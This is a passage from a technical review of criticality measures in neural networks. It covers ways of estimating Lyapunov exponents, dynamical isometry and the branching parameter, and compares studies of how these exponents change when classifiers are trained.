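Each round multiplies the component of v along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually aligns with the most stretched direction. The length of Jv is then the estimate of Λ. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) uses this method to avoid computing the Jacobian. Libraries did not always support forward differentiation, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) explains how to do it using backward differentiation. Each round takes about two passes, regardless of the number of outputs.

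The estimate can never exceed Λ, because no direction is stretched by more than Λ, but it can fall short if other singular values are close to the largest. For a network with 784 inputs, one singular value of 2 and all the rest at 1.9, a typical random start gives 1.90 after ten rounds and 1.98 after forty. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes a similar underestimate for a different matrix, that of the second derivatives of the loss during training, whose top values cluster together. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) argues that convergence is slow and not guaranteed. It recommends the Lanczos algorithm instead, which takes about as much computation per round but combines the vectors from all the earlier rounds.

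I doubt that this error matters much for λ. Estimating Λ as 1.9 when it is 2 changes λ by about 0.005 in a ten-layer network, because the logarithm and the division by L both shrink the error. Accuracy matters more for a penalty on Λ itself, which is the goal of most of these papers.

### Following two nearby inputs

The method that needs the least computation uses two forward passes and no derivatives. It runs the network on an input and a slightly shifted copy, measures the distance between the two outputs, divides by the size of the shift, takes the logarithm and divides by L.

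The main weakness is that a random shift spreads over all the input directions, so only a small part of it lies along the one that defines Λ. In a network with 784 inputs where one direction grows 100-fold and the others keep their size, a random shift typically grows by a factor of only 3.7. With ten layers, that gives an estimate of 0.13, while λ is 0.46. Repeating the test with other random shifts helps very little, since nearly all of them have the same problem.

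A shift that is too large pushes neurons into the flat parts of their activation curves, so the growth no longer matches that of a tiny disturbance. A shift that is too small is lost in rounding error, because single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits. The size matters less in ReLU networks, which are exactly linear in a region around almost every input, so any shift that stays inside the region gives the right growth for its direction.

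The method suits long runs better because a random shift has time to turn toward the fastest-growing direction. Feng and colleagues, who fed each network's output back in hundreds of times, used it for their deepest networks. But the distance can't grow beyond the range of the activity. If the shift starts at a millionth of that range, the formula can give at most 0.028 per pass after 500 passes, however chaotic the network is. Rescaling the difference after every step, as Lesser and Chowdhury did, avoids this limit.

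### The Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. Dividing the norm by √N, where N is the number of inputs, gives the growth of a disturbance in a typical direction.

The norm is easy to estimate by sampling random combinations of the outputs, with one backward pass for each. It is a common stand-in for Λ, and *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) justifies this with the inequality

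‖J‖² / rank(J) ≤ Λ² ≤ ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. How useful this is depends on the rank. For a classifier with ten outputs, it fixes Λ to within a factor of √10, an uncertainty of 0.12 in λ with ten layers. If J has rank 784, the factor is 28 and the uncertainty is 0.33, which is larger than most of the exponents that anyone wants to distinguish from zero.

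Feng and colleagues use the norm divided by √N, with the critical point at 1. To justify this, they treat the entries of J as independent random numbers with mean zero. For a large matrix of this kind, the normalised norm matches the size of the largest eigenvalue, which controls the effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. They acknowledge that the weights of a trained network are correlated and suspect that this explains small deviations in one of their networks. They also tried multiplying the Jacobians of successive passes and finding the largest eigenvalue of the product, but rounding turned many entries into zeros and made the result unreliable.

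The normalisation also needs care when J isn't square. If J for a digit classifier had ten singular values of 1, Λ would be 1, but J's Frobenius norm divided by √784 would be 0.11. This is because changing the pixels along 774 of the 784 independent directions would not affect the ten outputs. Feng and colleagues avoid this by cutting their networks at a layer as large as the image.

### Repeated orthogonalisation

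A network has as many exponents as J has singular values, and the full set is its Lyapunov spectrum. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to compute the spectrum for recurrent networks, which follows many disturbances at once. The method starts with a set of perpendicular disturbances of length 1 and multiplies them all by the Jacobian at each time step. This changes their lengths and tilts them toward the fastest-growing direction. A QR decomposition then splits the result into a new set of perpendicular disturbances of length 1, which are used in the next step, and a triangular matrix with the stretching factors on its diagonal. The logarithm of each stretching factor is added to a running total for that disturbance. Each total divided by the number of steps is an exponent.

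The repeated correction is needed because rounding errors make a long product of Jacobians inaccurate. If one direction grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and another shrinks by half, their sizes differ by a factor of about 10³⁴ after 100 steps. Double-precision numbers carry only about 16 digits, so the smaller exponents would be lost to rounding.

Vogt and colleagues ran 100 steps on each of ten input sequences and averaged the results. The calculation took about 4% of the time needed to train the network. Orthogonalisation takes the most computation, so doing it only every few steps saves most of the computing time. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) suggests choosing the interval from a short trial run.

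Disturbances need time to line up with the directions that define the exponents, which is a problem in a feedforward network. A recurrent network can run for a while before their growth is counted, but a ten-layer classifier has too few layers for this, so the first running total measures the growth of whichever disturbance came first in the starting set. If that set consists of single-pixel changes, the first would be a change to a pixel in the corner of the image.

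The two-layer networks show how much the methods' results can differ. The nearby input in the table is shifted equally in both directions, and power iteration and orthogonalisation start from the same shift.

| Method | Diagonal W(2) | Swapping W(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value of J (exact λ) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Power iteration, one round | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| One nearby input | −0.12 | 0.18 |
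| Frobenius norm divided by √2 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Orthogonalisation, first exponent | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Product of the layers' largest singular values | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Largest eigenvalue of J | 0 | −0.17 |

The eigenvalue row has the wrong sign for the swapping network, even when computed exactly, because eigenvalues describe repeated passes in which each output becomes the next input. A single pass through this network can double a disturbance, but the next pass shrinks it, and two passes together halve any disturbance. A network can therefore be supercritical in a single pass but stable when its output is fed back as input.

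### Why λ is above zero at the critical point

In a wide random network at χ = 1, the edge of chaos, the maximum exponent is above zero, and its size can be calculated. For example, in one square layer with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/N, the squared singular values average 1 but spread from 0 to 4 when N is large. A typical disturbance therefore keeps its size, while the one that grows most doubles.

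For a stack of L such layers without activation functions, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give the exact value in the limit of infinite width:

Λ² = (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L

| Layers | Λ | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 0.004 |

For deep networks, Λ² is close to eL, so Λ grows with depth. But ln Λ grows much more slowly than L, so λ = (ln Λ)/L still goes to zero. Each layer can double a disturbance, so at 100 layers the product of the layers' largest singular values is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Λ itself is only about 16.5, because the directions of greatest stretching in independent random layers rarely line up. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, Λ² is close to 2eL.

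The conditions λ = 0 and χ = 1 therefore pick out different networks. Bringing the ten-layer stack to λ = 0 would require shrinking its weights until χ was about 0.72. A typical disturbance would then lose 81% of its size by the last layer, and mean-field theory would place the network well inside the ordered phase. Which condition should define criticality depends on whether the question concerns the direction that grows most or a typical one.

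The size of the excess also depends on the shape of J. The formula assumes that the network has as many inputs and outputs as neurons in each hidden layer. If a network has ten outputs and very wide hidden layers, J stretches at most ten directions, and before training it stretches them all by nearly the same factor. The same is true of the networks in Storm and colleagues' simplest experiments, which have two inputs and so at most two stretched directions. So one can't correct the exponent of every ten-layer network by subtracting 0.17.

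Some papers leave out the factor of ½, which can look like a similar discrepancy. Storm and colleagues write the mean-field exponent of a random network as log(GV), without the ½, where G is a constant that depends on the activation function. A network that they initialise at an exponent of −0.2 therefore shrinks a typical disturbance by about 10% per layer, not the 18% a reader would expect from taking the exponent at face value. Kuehn and Wöhrer define λ from the singular value in one formula and from its square, without the ½, in another, so their two expressions differ by a factor of two.

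### Dynamical isometry

The condition λ = 0 constrains only the most stretched direction. The two-layer network with the diagonal W(2) has singular values 1 and 0.5. In a stack of 25 copies of this network, λ is still exactly 0, but any disturbance in the second direction shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size. An error signal travelling backwards along that direction would vanish.

*Dynamical isometry* is the much stronger condition that all the singular values of J are close to 1, so that every disturbance roughly keeps its size. It is easy to achieve in a network without activation functions by making the weight matrices orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of its input, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all the singular values of J are exactly 1 at any depth.

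Whether isometry is possible also depends on how many neurons are on the straight part of the activation function. A random ReLU network has half its neurons switched off, and Pennington and colleagues show that Λ² then grows in proportion to depth even with orthogonal weights, so isometry is impossible. Tanh-like networks can achieve it if the weights are orthogonal and the signals are small enough to stay near the middle of the curve. Pennington and colleagues use a simplified tanh that is straight between −1 and 1 and flat outside. If 99% of the neurons are on the straight part, a critical network with 100 layers has Λ of about 1.65 with orthogonal weights, compared with more than 16 with Gaussian weights.

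They tested whether this affects learning by training networks of 200 layers and 400 neurons per layer on CIFAR10, all starting at χ = 1. One group used tanh with V = 1.05, which kept signals small, another used tanh with V = 2, and a third used ReLU. The small-signal tanh networks with orthogonal weights learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and this held for four training algorithms. The fairest comparison is between orthogonal and Gaussian weights within one group, because the activation function is the same. That difference was large for tanh with V = 1.05 and small for the other two groups, as the theory predicts.

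However, the best starting point was slightly away from perfect isometry, with small but nonzero signals. Networks that began there stayed closer to isometry later in training, learned fastest, and reached the best accuracy on new images. Evidently, how the singular values respond to training matters as well as their initial values.

### The exponent of the training process

Another exponent with the same name is computed from the weights during training. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, treat the complete set of weights as the state and each pass through the training data as one time step. They copy a network, shift every weight in the copy by at most about 10⁻⁸, train both networks in the same way and track the distance between their weights. The exponent is the growth rate of that distance. The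 images stay the same, and the formula does not include the number of layers.

Their main example is a tanh network with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons that learns to classify handwritten digits. With a learning rate of 10, far above the usual range, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data and then levelled off. The average exponent over 50 random starting points was 0.68 per pass, so the distance nearly doubled with each pass. The exponent turned positive somewhere between learning rates of 1 and 10, and the network reached 90% accuracy on new images fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5.

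Jiménez-González and colleagues present this as evidence for Langton's edge-of-chaos hypothesis, but say they do not consider stability from input to output. The exponent for training and the input-to-output exponent λ can have opposite signs. If the weights are very small, differences between images shrink as they pass through the network, so λ is negative, but a large enough learning rate can still make two nearly identical copies of the network diverge during training. Finding that a good learning rate lies at the onset of chaos in training is therefore not evidence that the trained network's λ is near zero.

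## The branching parameter, from brain recordings to deep networks

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how a small change to a network's input propagates, whereas the branching parameter σ measures how the activity itself propagates. σ comes from branching processes, models in which each individual in a population independently produces a random number of others and then disappears. σ is the average number each individual produces. *p-Adic statistical field theory of fluctuation effects in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) gives the Galton–Watson process of population genetics as the classical example. For neurons, *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* defines σ as the average number of neurons that one active neuron activates at the next time step.

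Suppose each active unit triggers two others with probability σ/2 and none otherwise. Starting from one unit, the average number active after n steps is σⁿ.

| σ | Average number active after 10 steps | Average number active after 50 steps | Chance that activity never dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 | 1 in 3 |

At σ = 1 the average number of active units stays constant, yet every cascade eventually stops. After 10 steps only 14% of cascades are still going, with an average of about seven active units each. The critical value therefore describes an average over cascades that vary widely.

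Nothing in this model limits growth, so a supercritical branching process diverges, which brain activity can't do. *A devil's advocate view on 'self-organized' brain criticality* (2021) points this out and argues that what some neuroscientists had called a branching model is really a random network with an absorbing state, a silent state that the network can't leave on its own. Below the critical point the difference hardly matters, because activity dies out exponentially in both. Above it, activity in a real network grows only until it saturates.

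### Measuring σ in slices of cortex

In 2003 the neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz measured σ in cultured slices of rat cortex, each lying on a grid of 60 electrodes. They did it in three steps:

1. They counted an electrode as active whenever its voltage dipped below a threshold.
2. They cut the recording into bins of about 4 milliseconds and treated every unbroken run of bins with activity as one cascade, or avalanche.
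3. For each avalanche, they divided the number of electrodes active in the second bin by the number active in the first, and then averaged over avalanches.

Beggs and Plenz ignored later bins because an electrode that has just been active is unlikely to be active again for about 20 milliseconds. The average σ was 1.04 for avalanches that began at a single electrode and 0.90 for those that began at several. The 0.90 is probably too low, since two electrodes can trigger the same third one. Single avalanches gave ratios from 1/59 to 59, so the method needs tens of thousands of them. When they shifted the event times at random by up to 4 milliseconds, σ fell to 0.7, which suggests that the value near 1 reflects the order in which electrodes became active and not just how often they did.

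The value of σ also depends on the width of the time bins, even for the same recording. Beggs and Plenz found that σ reached 1 at a width of about 4 milliseconds, close to the average delay of 4.2 milliseconds between successive events. That delay is a sensible choice of bin width.

Electrodes rarely became active twice in one avalanche, so Beggs and Plenz used feedforward networks in their simulations. The networks had three or four layers of 6 to 14 on/off units, and each unit could activate two or three units in the next layer. The output carried the most information about the input when σ was about 1.1, and this value approached 1.04 as the layers got wider.

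Haldeman and Beggs (2005) fitted a branching process to the recordings and looked for metastable states, which are recurring patterns of activity. The model had the most metastable states at σ = 1, where its dynamics were also neutral, with no attraction toward any particular pattern. This connects σ with the Lyapunov exponent, because neutral dynamics neither shrink nor enlarge the difference between two nearby patterns.

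Their paper gave cortex treated with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition and causes epileptic activity, as an example of σ above 1. Plenz (2005), in *Comment on “Critical branching captures activity in living neural networks”*, replied that the measured σ fell from 0.97 in seven untreated cultures to 0.65 in five treated ones. The number of metastable states did not differ significantly between the two groups. Too much activity can lower σ by saturating the electrodes, which may explain this result. If a burst activates 40 of the 60 electrodes in its first time bin, only 20 are left to respond in the second, so the ratio can't exceed 0.5 however strongly the neurons excite one another. Beggs and Plenz's formula corrects for this only approximately.

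Recording only some of the neurons causes a different error, making the usual estimate of σ too low. In *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) tested that estimate on a simulated network with a true σ of 0.9. They got 0.31 when they sampled a tenth of the neurons and 0.05 when they sampled a hundredth. A feedforward network on a computer doesn't have this problem, because every neuron is visible. Recurrent networks can still have it if researchers read only part of their state. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained Long Short-Term Memory networks to classify film reviews and counted how many hidden units were unusually far from their average at each time step. This count leaves out a second set of values that the networks store, so Ren and Feng used Wilting and Priesemann's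 corrected estimator. The estimated σ was about 0.9 for the smallest trained networks and lower for larger ones.

### From time steps to layers

In a feedforward network, the natural counterpart of σ is the number of active neurons in one layer divided by the number in the previous layer. Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown (2012), in *Neutral stability, rate propagation, and critical branching in feedforward networks*, measured this ratio in random networks with 20 on/off neurons per layer, averaging over layers, repeated trials and input levels. Each neuron fired if it received at least a set number of spikes. When that number was one, the networks behaved much as the branching picture predicts. Activity died out after a few layers when σ was below 1 and rose to nearly the maximum when σ was above 1, and in both cases the strength of the input became hard to infer from the output. With σ near 1,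 different input levels remained distinct.

Even there, σ depends on how many neurons are active as well as on the connections. In the network they show as critical, one active neuron triggers an average of 1.29 neurons in the next layer, but ten trigger only about 9.7, because some spikes land on the same neuron, and all twenty trigger about 14.7. The ratio of triggered to active neurons falls from 1.29 to 0.74 as activity increases, and σ is an average over this range.

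When neurons needed seven spikes to fire, there was still a connection strength at which σ was about 1, but these networks tended to transmit only very low or very high activity. The average ratio can be 1 even when some inputs die out and others saturate the network.

### Two definitions of activity

The neurons of a modern deep network are not on or off, so counting the active ones requires an arbitrary threshold. Vock and Meisel avoided this in their 2025 paper by defining a layer's activity as the average absolute value of its neurons. Their version of the branching parameter is

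σ = (activity of the output layer) / (activity of the input layer)

where the input layer is the image and the output layer is the set of logits. In 2026 Vock and Meisel kept the ratio but changed the definition of activity. They run a batch of images through the network, take the standard deviation of each neuron's value across the batch, and average these over the layer. A neuron that has the same large value for every image counts fully under the absolute-value definition and not at all under the standard-deviation definition.

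This matters most for networks with thresholds in the ordered phase. In a wide tanh network with a weight variance V of 1 and a threshold variance of 0.05, the mean-field rule predicts that the variance of the summed inputs settles at about 0.19. A typical logit then has an absolute value of about 0.35 if the last layer has the same V and threshold variance. If the input activity is 0.5, the absolute-value definition gives σ ≈ 0.7 at any depth. The perturbation gain χ, however, is about 0.76, so the difference between two images shrinks by about 13% per layer. After 50 layers only about a thousandth of it is left, and the standard-deviation definition gives σ of around 0.001. The neurons are still active, but each has almost the same value for every image, so the network is useless as a classifier, and only the standard-deviation definition detects this.

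The choice of definition also affects the input activity. Both papers map the pixels of handwritten digits to the range −1 to 1, so that black background is −1. Under the absolute-value definition, a blank image therefore has an input activity of 1, the highest possible. Under the standard-deviation definition, a pixel that is background in every image of the batch contributes nothing, which seems more sensible, but σ then depends on the batch. A batch of similar images has a lower input activity than a varied one, and a batch of identical images has none, which leaves σ undefined.

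### One ratio for the whole depth

Vock and Meisel define σ as the growth in activity over the whole network, whereas in a branching process it is the growth per step. Under their definition, a 50-layer network with an input activity of 0.5 and a logit activity of 2 has σ = 4, and its distance from criticality, Σ = |1 − σ|, is 3. Yet its activity grows by an average factor of only 4^(1/50) ≈ 1.028 per layer, which in a branching process would count as barely supercritical.

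Σ is also asymmetric around the critical point. Since σ can't be negative, Σ can't exceed 1 on the subcritical side, but it has no upper limit on the supercritical side. A network in which the signal vanishes completely has Σ = 1, so it appears closer to criticality than the 50-layer network whose signal grows by 2.8% per layer. Vock and Meisel chose Σ to make the relationship between σ and accuracy more linear across the image classifiers they compared. |log σ|/L would be fairer for comparing networks on both sides, since at L = 50 it is 0.028 for both σ = 4 and σ = ¼, and it is infinite when the signal vanishes.

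### When σ and λ disagree

In a tanh network at the critical point, σ can be far below 1 while λ is close to 0. Above the critical point, σ can be close to 1 even though λ is well above 0.

In a wide tanh network with V = 2 and no thresholds, activity grows or shrinks until its average absolute value is about 0.48 and then stays there, so the ratio between successive layers is exactly 1 from that layer on. The gain χ at this plateau is about 1.11, so a typical disturbance grows by about 5% per layer, or twelvefold over 50 layers, and λ is above 0.05. The flat ends of the tanh curve cap the activity, but many neurons remain on the steep middle part, where they keep enlarging small differences. The network is therefore supercritical by λ, even though it is critical by the ratio between layers. Activity reaches a plateau for every V above 1, so the ratio between deep layers doesn't measure how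 far past the critical point a network is.

σ instead shows how large the plateau is relative to the input. If the input activity is also 0.48, σ at the last hidden layer is 1. In their 2025 simulations of very deep networks, Vock and Meisel used inputs between −0.001 and 0.001, with an average absolute value of 0.0005. The V = 2 network would amplify such inputs to the same plateau, and σ would be almost 1,000. Weak signals stay on the steep part of the curve for about the first 20 layers, so the growth rate of a typical disturbance would also rise, but only from 0.05 to about 0.17.

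Vock and Meisel (2026) found that σ and λ reach their critical values together in networks adjusted by a local rule, under which each neuron strengthens or weakens its incoming weights according to its own activity. Because the rule sets each neuron's target activity equal to that of the input, it pushes σ almost directly toward 1, so λ also reaching its critical value is the more informative result.

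The clearest separation between the two kinds of criticality comes from a model of spiking neurons. In *Is cortical criticality unique?*, Kanders and Stoop (2018) simulated 128 neurons with random recurrent connections, varied the strength of the synapses, and identified the critical network by its avalanches instead of by σ. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive in the subcritical, critical and supercritical networks, at 17.8 per second in the first two and 16.4 in the third. If the two kinds of criticality coincided, it would have changed sign at the critical network.

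The chaos probably came from a single neuron, which Kanders and Stoop had made fire by itself to create spontaneous activity. That neuron was chaotic even in isolation, with an exponent of 20 per second, or about 18 with outside input. Stronger synapses spread its chaos to more neurons, so the sum of the positive exponents rose from 28 to 46 to 88 per second, even though the largest one barely changed.

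This mechanism can't operate in an ordinary deep network, because a tanh or ReLU neuron has no dynamics of its own. Kanders and Stoop note that the studies in which both transitions occurred together used such simple units. Their result shows that the two transitions can occur separately, but it's weak evidence that they do so in an image classifier, for which the tanh plateau is the more relevant case.

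### The units of the output and the input

A classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, so multiplying the last layer's weights and thresholds by a positive number c scales every logit by c without changing any choice. This multiplies σ by c. It also multiplies the largest singular value Λ by c, which adds (log c)/L to λ. The scale of the pixels affects both λ and σ. For example, doubling every pixel value and halving the first layer's weights to compensate halves σ.

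For the 50-layer network with an input activity of 0.5 and a logit activity of 2, this gives:

| Change to the network | σ | Σ | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Last layer divided by 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.028 |
| Last layer multiplied by 10 | 40 | 39 | +0.046 |
| Pixel values doubled, first-layer weights halved | 2 | 1 | −0.014 |
| Pixel values multiplied by 255, first-layer weights divided by 255 | 0.016 | 0.98 | −0.11 |

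All five networks classify every image identically. Any network whose activity hasn't vanished can be given σ = 1 in this way, so Σ = 0 alone is not evidence of how well the network classifies. λ is less sensitive, but a tenfold change in the logits of a ten-layer network moves it by 0.23, which is enough to change its sign in many cases.

The pixel range affects the two definitions of activity differently. Rescaling pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles their values and then subtracts 1. The standard deviation across a batch doubles, since subtracting a constant doesn't change it. The average absolute value depends on both the doubling and the shift, and for a blank image it goes from 0 to 1.

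The scale of the logits affects the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, so training with cross-entropy can increase σ. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, multiplying the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Gradient descent can therefore keep raising both σ and λ by enlarging the last layer's weights, even if the hidden layers pass signals on exactly as before. With squared error the targets have a fixed size, so scaling the logits beyond them doesn't lower the loss.

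Measuring σ at the last hidden layer removes the effect of the last layer's weights, but σ can still change when the network's output doesn't. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and thresholds going into any hidden layer by a positive c and dividing the weights leaving it by c doesn't change the output. If that layer is the last hidden one, σ measured there is again c times as large. In a tanh network, this rescaling generally changes the output, because multiplying the input to tanh by c doesn't multiply its output by c.

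## Exponents before and after training

Two early studies measured λ in trained networks with a single pass per input, and they seem to disagree. Storm and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Physical Review Letters*, 2024) found that training small tanh networks left their exponents centred near zero. Liu, Akashi and colleagues (*Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) concluded that training makes networks amplify differences more strongly.

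### Ridges along the decision boundary

Storm and colleagues began with a task in which each input is a point in a plane, and the network has to output +1 on one side of a circle and −1 on the other. They used 40,000 points, 90% of them for training, and trained fully connected tanh networks of various widths and depths to minimize squared error. All the networks classified at least 98% of points correctly. Storm and colleagues then computed λ across the plane, taking J only up to the last hidden layer.

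In narrow, deep networks, λ formed a ridge along the circle, a thin strip of large positive values with much lower values on both sides. It formed there because a point just inside the circle and a point just outside it can be very close together, yet their outputs have to differ by 2, so the network must stretch the gap between them. Away from the circle, nearby points have the same target, so the network can let their differences shrink.

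Fluid dynamicists use the same kind of ridge to find the lines in a flow that separate regions of fluid that end up in different places. The direction of greatest stretching also behaves as it does in a fluid. As Storm and colleagues added layers, it turned until it was perpendicular to the ridge, so a step across the boundary changed the output far more than a step along it. The link between high exponents and decision boundaries was not entirely new. Liu and colleagues credit it to Kondo, Sunada and Niiyama, who analysed shallow networks in 2021.

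### How much stretching the task needs

The ridges sharpened with depth, but L·λ on the ridge levelled off at a constant as the number of layers L grew. Since L·λ is the logarithm of Λ, the total stretching across the boundary also levelled off. Storm and colleagues attribute this to training, which only requires the network to turn the distance between neighbouring points of opposite classes into an output difference of about 1.

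As a rough estimate, 36,000 points in a square with sides of length 2 are typically about 0.01 apart. Stretching that distance to 1 takes Λ = 100, so L·λ is about 4.6 at any depth, and λ on the ridge falls toward zero as layers are added. Four times as many points would halve the spacing and raise L·λ by 0.7. Consistent with this, the 2023 preprint by Storm and colleagues reports a higher plateau for denser data. It also reports that the second singular value of J keeps shrinking exponentially with depth, so a deep network stretches one direction by a fixed factor and flattens the other.

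Away from the boundary, the exponent behaves differently. At the centre of the plane, the measurements roughly fit

L·λ ≈ −C·L + log N

where N is the width and C is a positive constant. The background therefore sinks as the network gets deeper and rises slowly as it gets wider. A ridge disappears when the background reaches its height, which happens at a width of about exp(R + C·L), where R is the constant value of L·λ on the ridge. Each extra layer multiplies this width by the same factor, so deep networks keep their ridges up to very large widths.

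A wide network without ridges can still classify the points, because its first layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that a weighted sum can separate the classes. Storm and colleagues tested this by freezing two hidden layers at their random starting weights and training only the output layer. The error fell as the layers got wider, although it stayed above that of a fully trained network. In the limit of infinite width, training barely changes the hidden weights, so λ at the last hidden layer would barely change either. A noticeable change in λ therefore requires a network narrow enough for training to alter its hidden layers.

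### Three starting points

The preprint tests whether training moves λ toward zero in a network with 8 hidden layers of 50 neurons, starting from weight variances V of about 0.82 (below the critical point), 1 (at it) and 1.22 (above it). At the lowest variance, most exponents were negative before training. During training, all three distributions of λ shifted until they were centred near zero.

The published version adds three qualifications. The final distribution doesn't depend on the starting variance if the initial exponent is not too large. The distribution is centred near zero when the network is narrow enough. Its shape, especially in the tails, keeps changing if training continues.

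Storm and colleagues argue that the distribution must centre around zero because the network needs positive exponents on the ridges at the boundary and negative ones elsewhere. But exponents of both signs need not average to zero. If a tenth of the inputs lie on a ridge with λ = 0.5 and the rest have λ = −0.3, the average is −0.22. The paper's fit also implies that the background at a fixed width becomes more negative as layers are added. The experiment is good evidence that training removes the effect of a slightly wrong starting variance, but weaker evidence that training ends at the critical point in general.

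### Handwritten digits

The second task was MNIST, for which Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to 98.88% accuracy. Each image has 784 pixels, so they couldn't plot λ directly over the input space. Instead they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the output layer, retrained only those two layers, and used the summed input to each of the two neurons as a coordinate.

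The digits formed ten clusters. λ was very small or negative in the middle of a cluster and much larger between clusters. On test images, the error rate and the uncertainty of the prediction both rose with λ. To measure uncertainty, they trained several networks from different random weights, averaged their probabilities for each image, and computed how widely the average was spread over the ten digits. This makes λ a possible warning sign for a single image, since computing it doesn't require the correct label. But a classifier's own confidence also drops near a boundary, so the correlation alone doesn't show that λ adds information.

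They also followed an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to change the classifier's answer. Along the path from a 9 toward a 4, λ was small at first, rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side. The direction in which the network most amplified changes correlated with the direction of the attack. Kuehn and Wöhrer apply this connection to networks with continuous depth, and propose suppressing exponents far from zero during training to make the networks more robust.

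As Storm and colleagues widened the MNIST networks, the average λ after training became positive and the spread of λ across images shrank toward zero, so a wide trained network was supercritical for nearly every image. In their narrow networks, the exponents were centred near zero.

### Four networks, layer by layer

Liu and colleagues used the same definition of λ on a wider range of networks, and also computed it for separate layers or groups of layers. Their first network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), another name for a fully connected network, with five layers. It sorted points in a plane into three classes. The other three were existing trained models:

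- ResNet-50, a residual image classifier with 50 layers, which they tested on one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset.
- An autoencoder based on a smaller residual network, ResNet-18. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image, and a decoder, which reconstructs it. This one worked on CIFAR10 images.
- BERT-mini, a transformer with four layers, which they tested on film reviews.

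The comparison networks had the same architectures but random weights. One set used the default initialization for each type of layer, and the other used Xavier initialization, which gives V = 1 when successive layers have the same size. The table shows the highest whole-network λ over all inputs.

| Network | Untrained, default weights | Untrained, Xavier weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.70 | −0.17 | 0.72 |
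| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| BERT-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The largest Lyapunov exponent rose with training in every network. Liu and colleagues conclude that training creates or strengthens expansion, which they argue networks use to separate inputs.

The exponents of individual layers were more mixed. In the trained MLP, they were mostly positive in the first three layers and mostly negative in the later ones. The average was 0.62 in the second layer, which nearly doubles a disturbance in the most stretched direction, and −2.45 in the fourth, which reduces one to about 9% of its size. Early expansion followed by contraction makes sense for a classifier, which has to separate the classes and then give every member of a class the same answer. The contraction outweighed the expansion, so λ for the whole network was negative on average.

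In the trained ResNet-50, the opening max-pooling stage and the four groups of residual layers expanded differences, and the final average-pooling stage contracted them. Training weakened expansion in the third group, where the average exponent fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The trained autoencoder contracted differences in the encoder (−0.09) and expanded them in the decoder (0.53), with an overall average exponent of 0.15.

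All four layers of the trained BERT-mini expanded perturbations, with average exponents of 0.41, 0.48 and 0.53 in the first three. Expansion was greater for longer reviews than for short ones, which are mostly padding. The exponent λ for the whole network averaged only 0.09. It would have been several times larger if successive layers had stretched the same directions.

### Why the conclusions differ

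Separating the average over inputs from the spread resolves much of the disagreement. In the MLP with default weights, training lowered the average λ from −0.77 to −1.34 and raised its standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.62. For five layers, an average of −0.77 means that Λ at a typical input is about 0.02, and −1.34 means about 0.001. Meanwhile, Λ at the most sensitive input rose from 0.03 to 36. Training therefore made this network much less sensitive at most points and about a thousand times more sensitive at a few. The maps of the plane show that those few lie along the class boundaries, as in the experiments by Storm and colleagues. The two studies found the same structure, but one emphasised the centre of the distribution and the other its positive end.

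The starting points also differ. Default weights for a fully connected layer with n inputs are uniform random numbers between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives V = 1/3. In mean-field theory, this is far inside the ordered phase, with a typical growth rate of −0.55 per layer for tanh and −0.90 for ReLU. A network that starts there shrinks all differences between inputs so much that it can hardly separate two classes until some of its exponents rise. Storm and colleagues started within about 20% of the critical variance, so their networks needed to change less.

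BERT-mini starts at the opposite extreme. Its random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, which with 256 activities per token gives V of only about 0.1. Signals would vanish in a plain network, but with residual connections each layer adds almost nothing to its input, so λ is close to zero. Liu and colleagues measured 0.01. From there λ has little room to fall, because the layers would have to shrink every direction at once. Almost anything the network learns will stretch some direction and raise λ, so the increase may be weak evidence that expansion is useful.

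The task can also force λ to rise. To reproduce an image, the autoencoder has to carry the differences between images through to its output at roughly full size, so Λ can't stay far below 1. A perfect copier would have Λ = 1 and λ = 0. The untrained autoencoder had an average λ of −0.21, meaning it shrank differences between inputs on average, so it could only succeed if λ rose to about zero or above. The measured value after training was 0.15, which is higher than copying requires, so the need to copy doesn't explain the whole rise.

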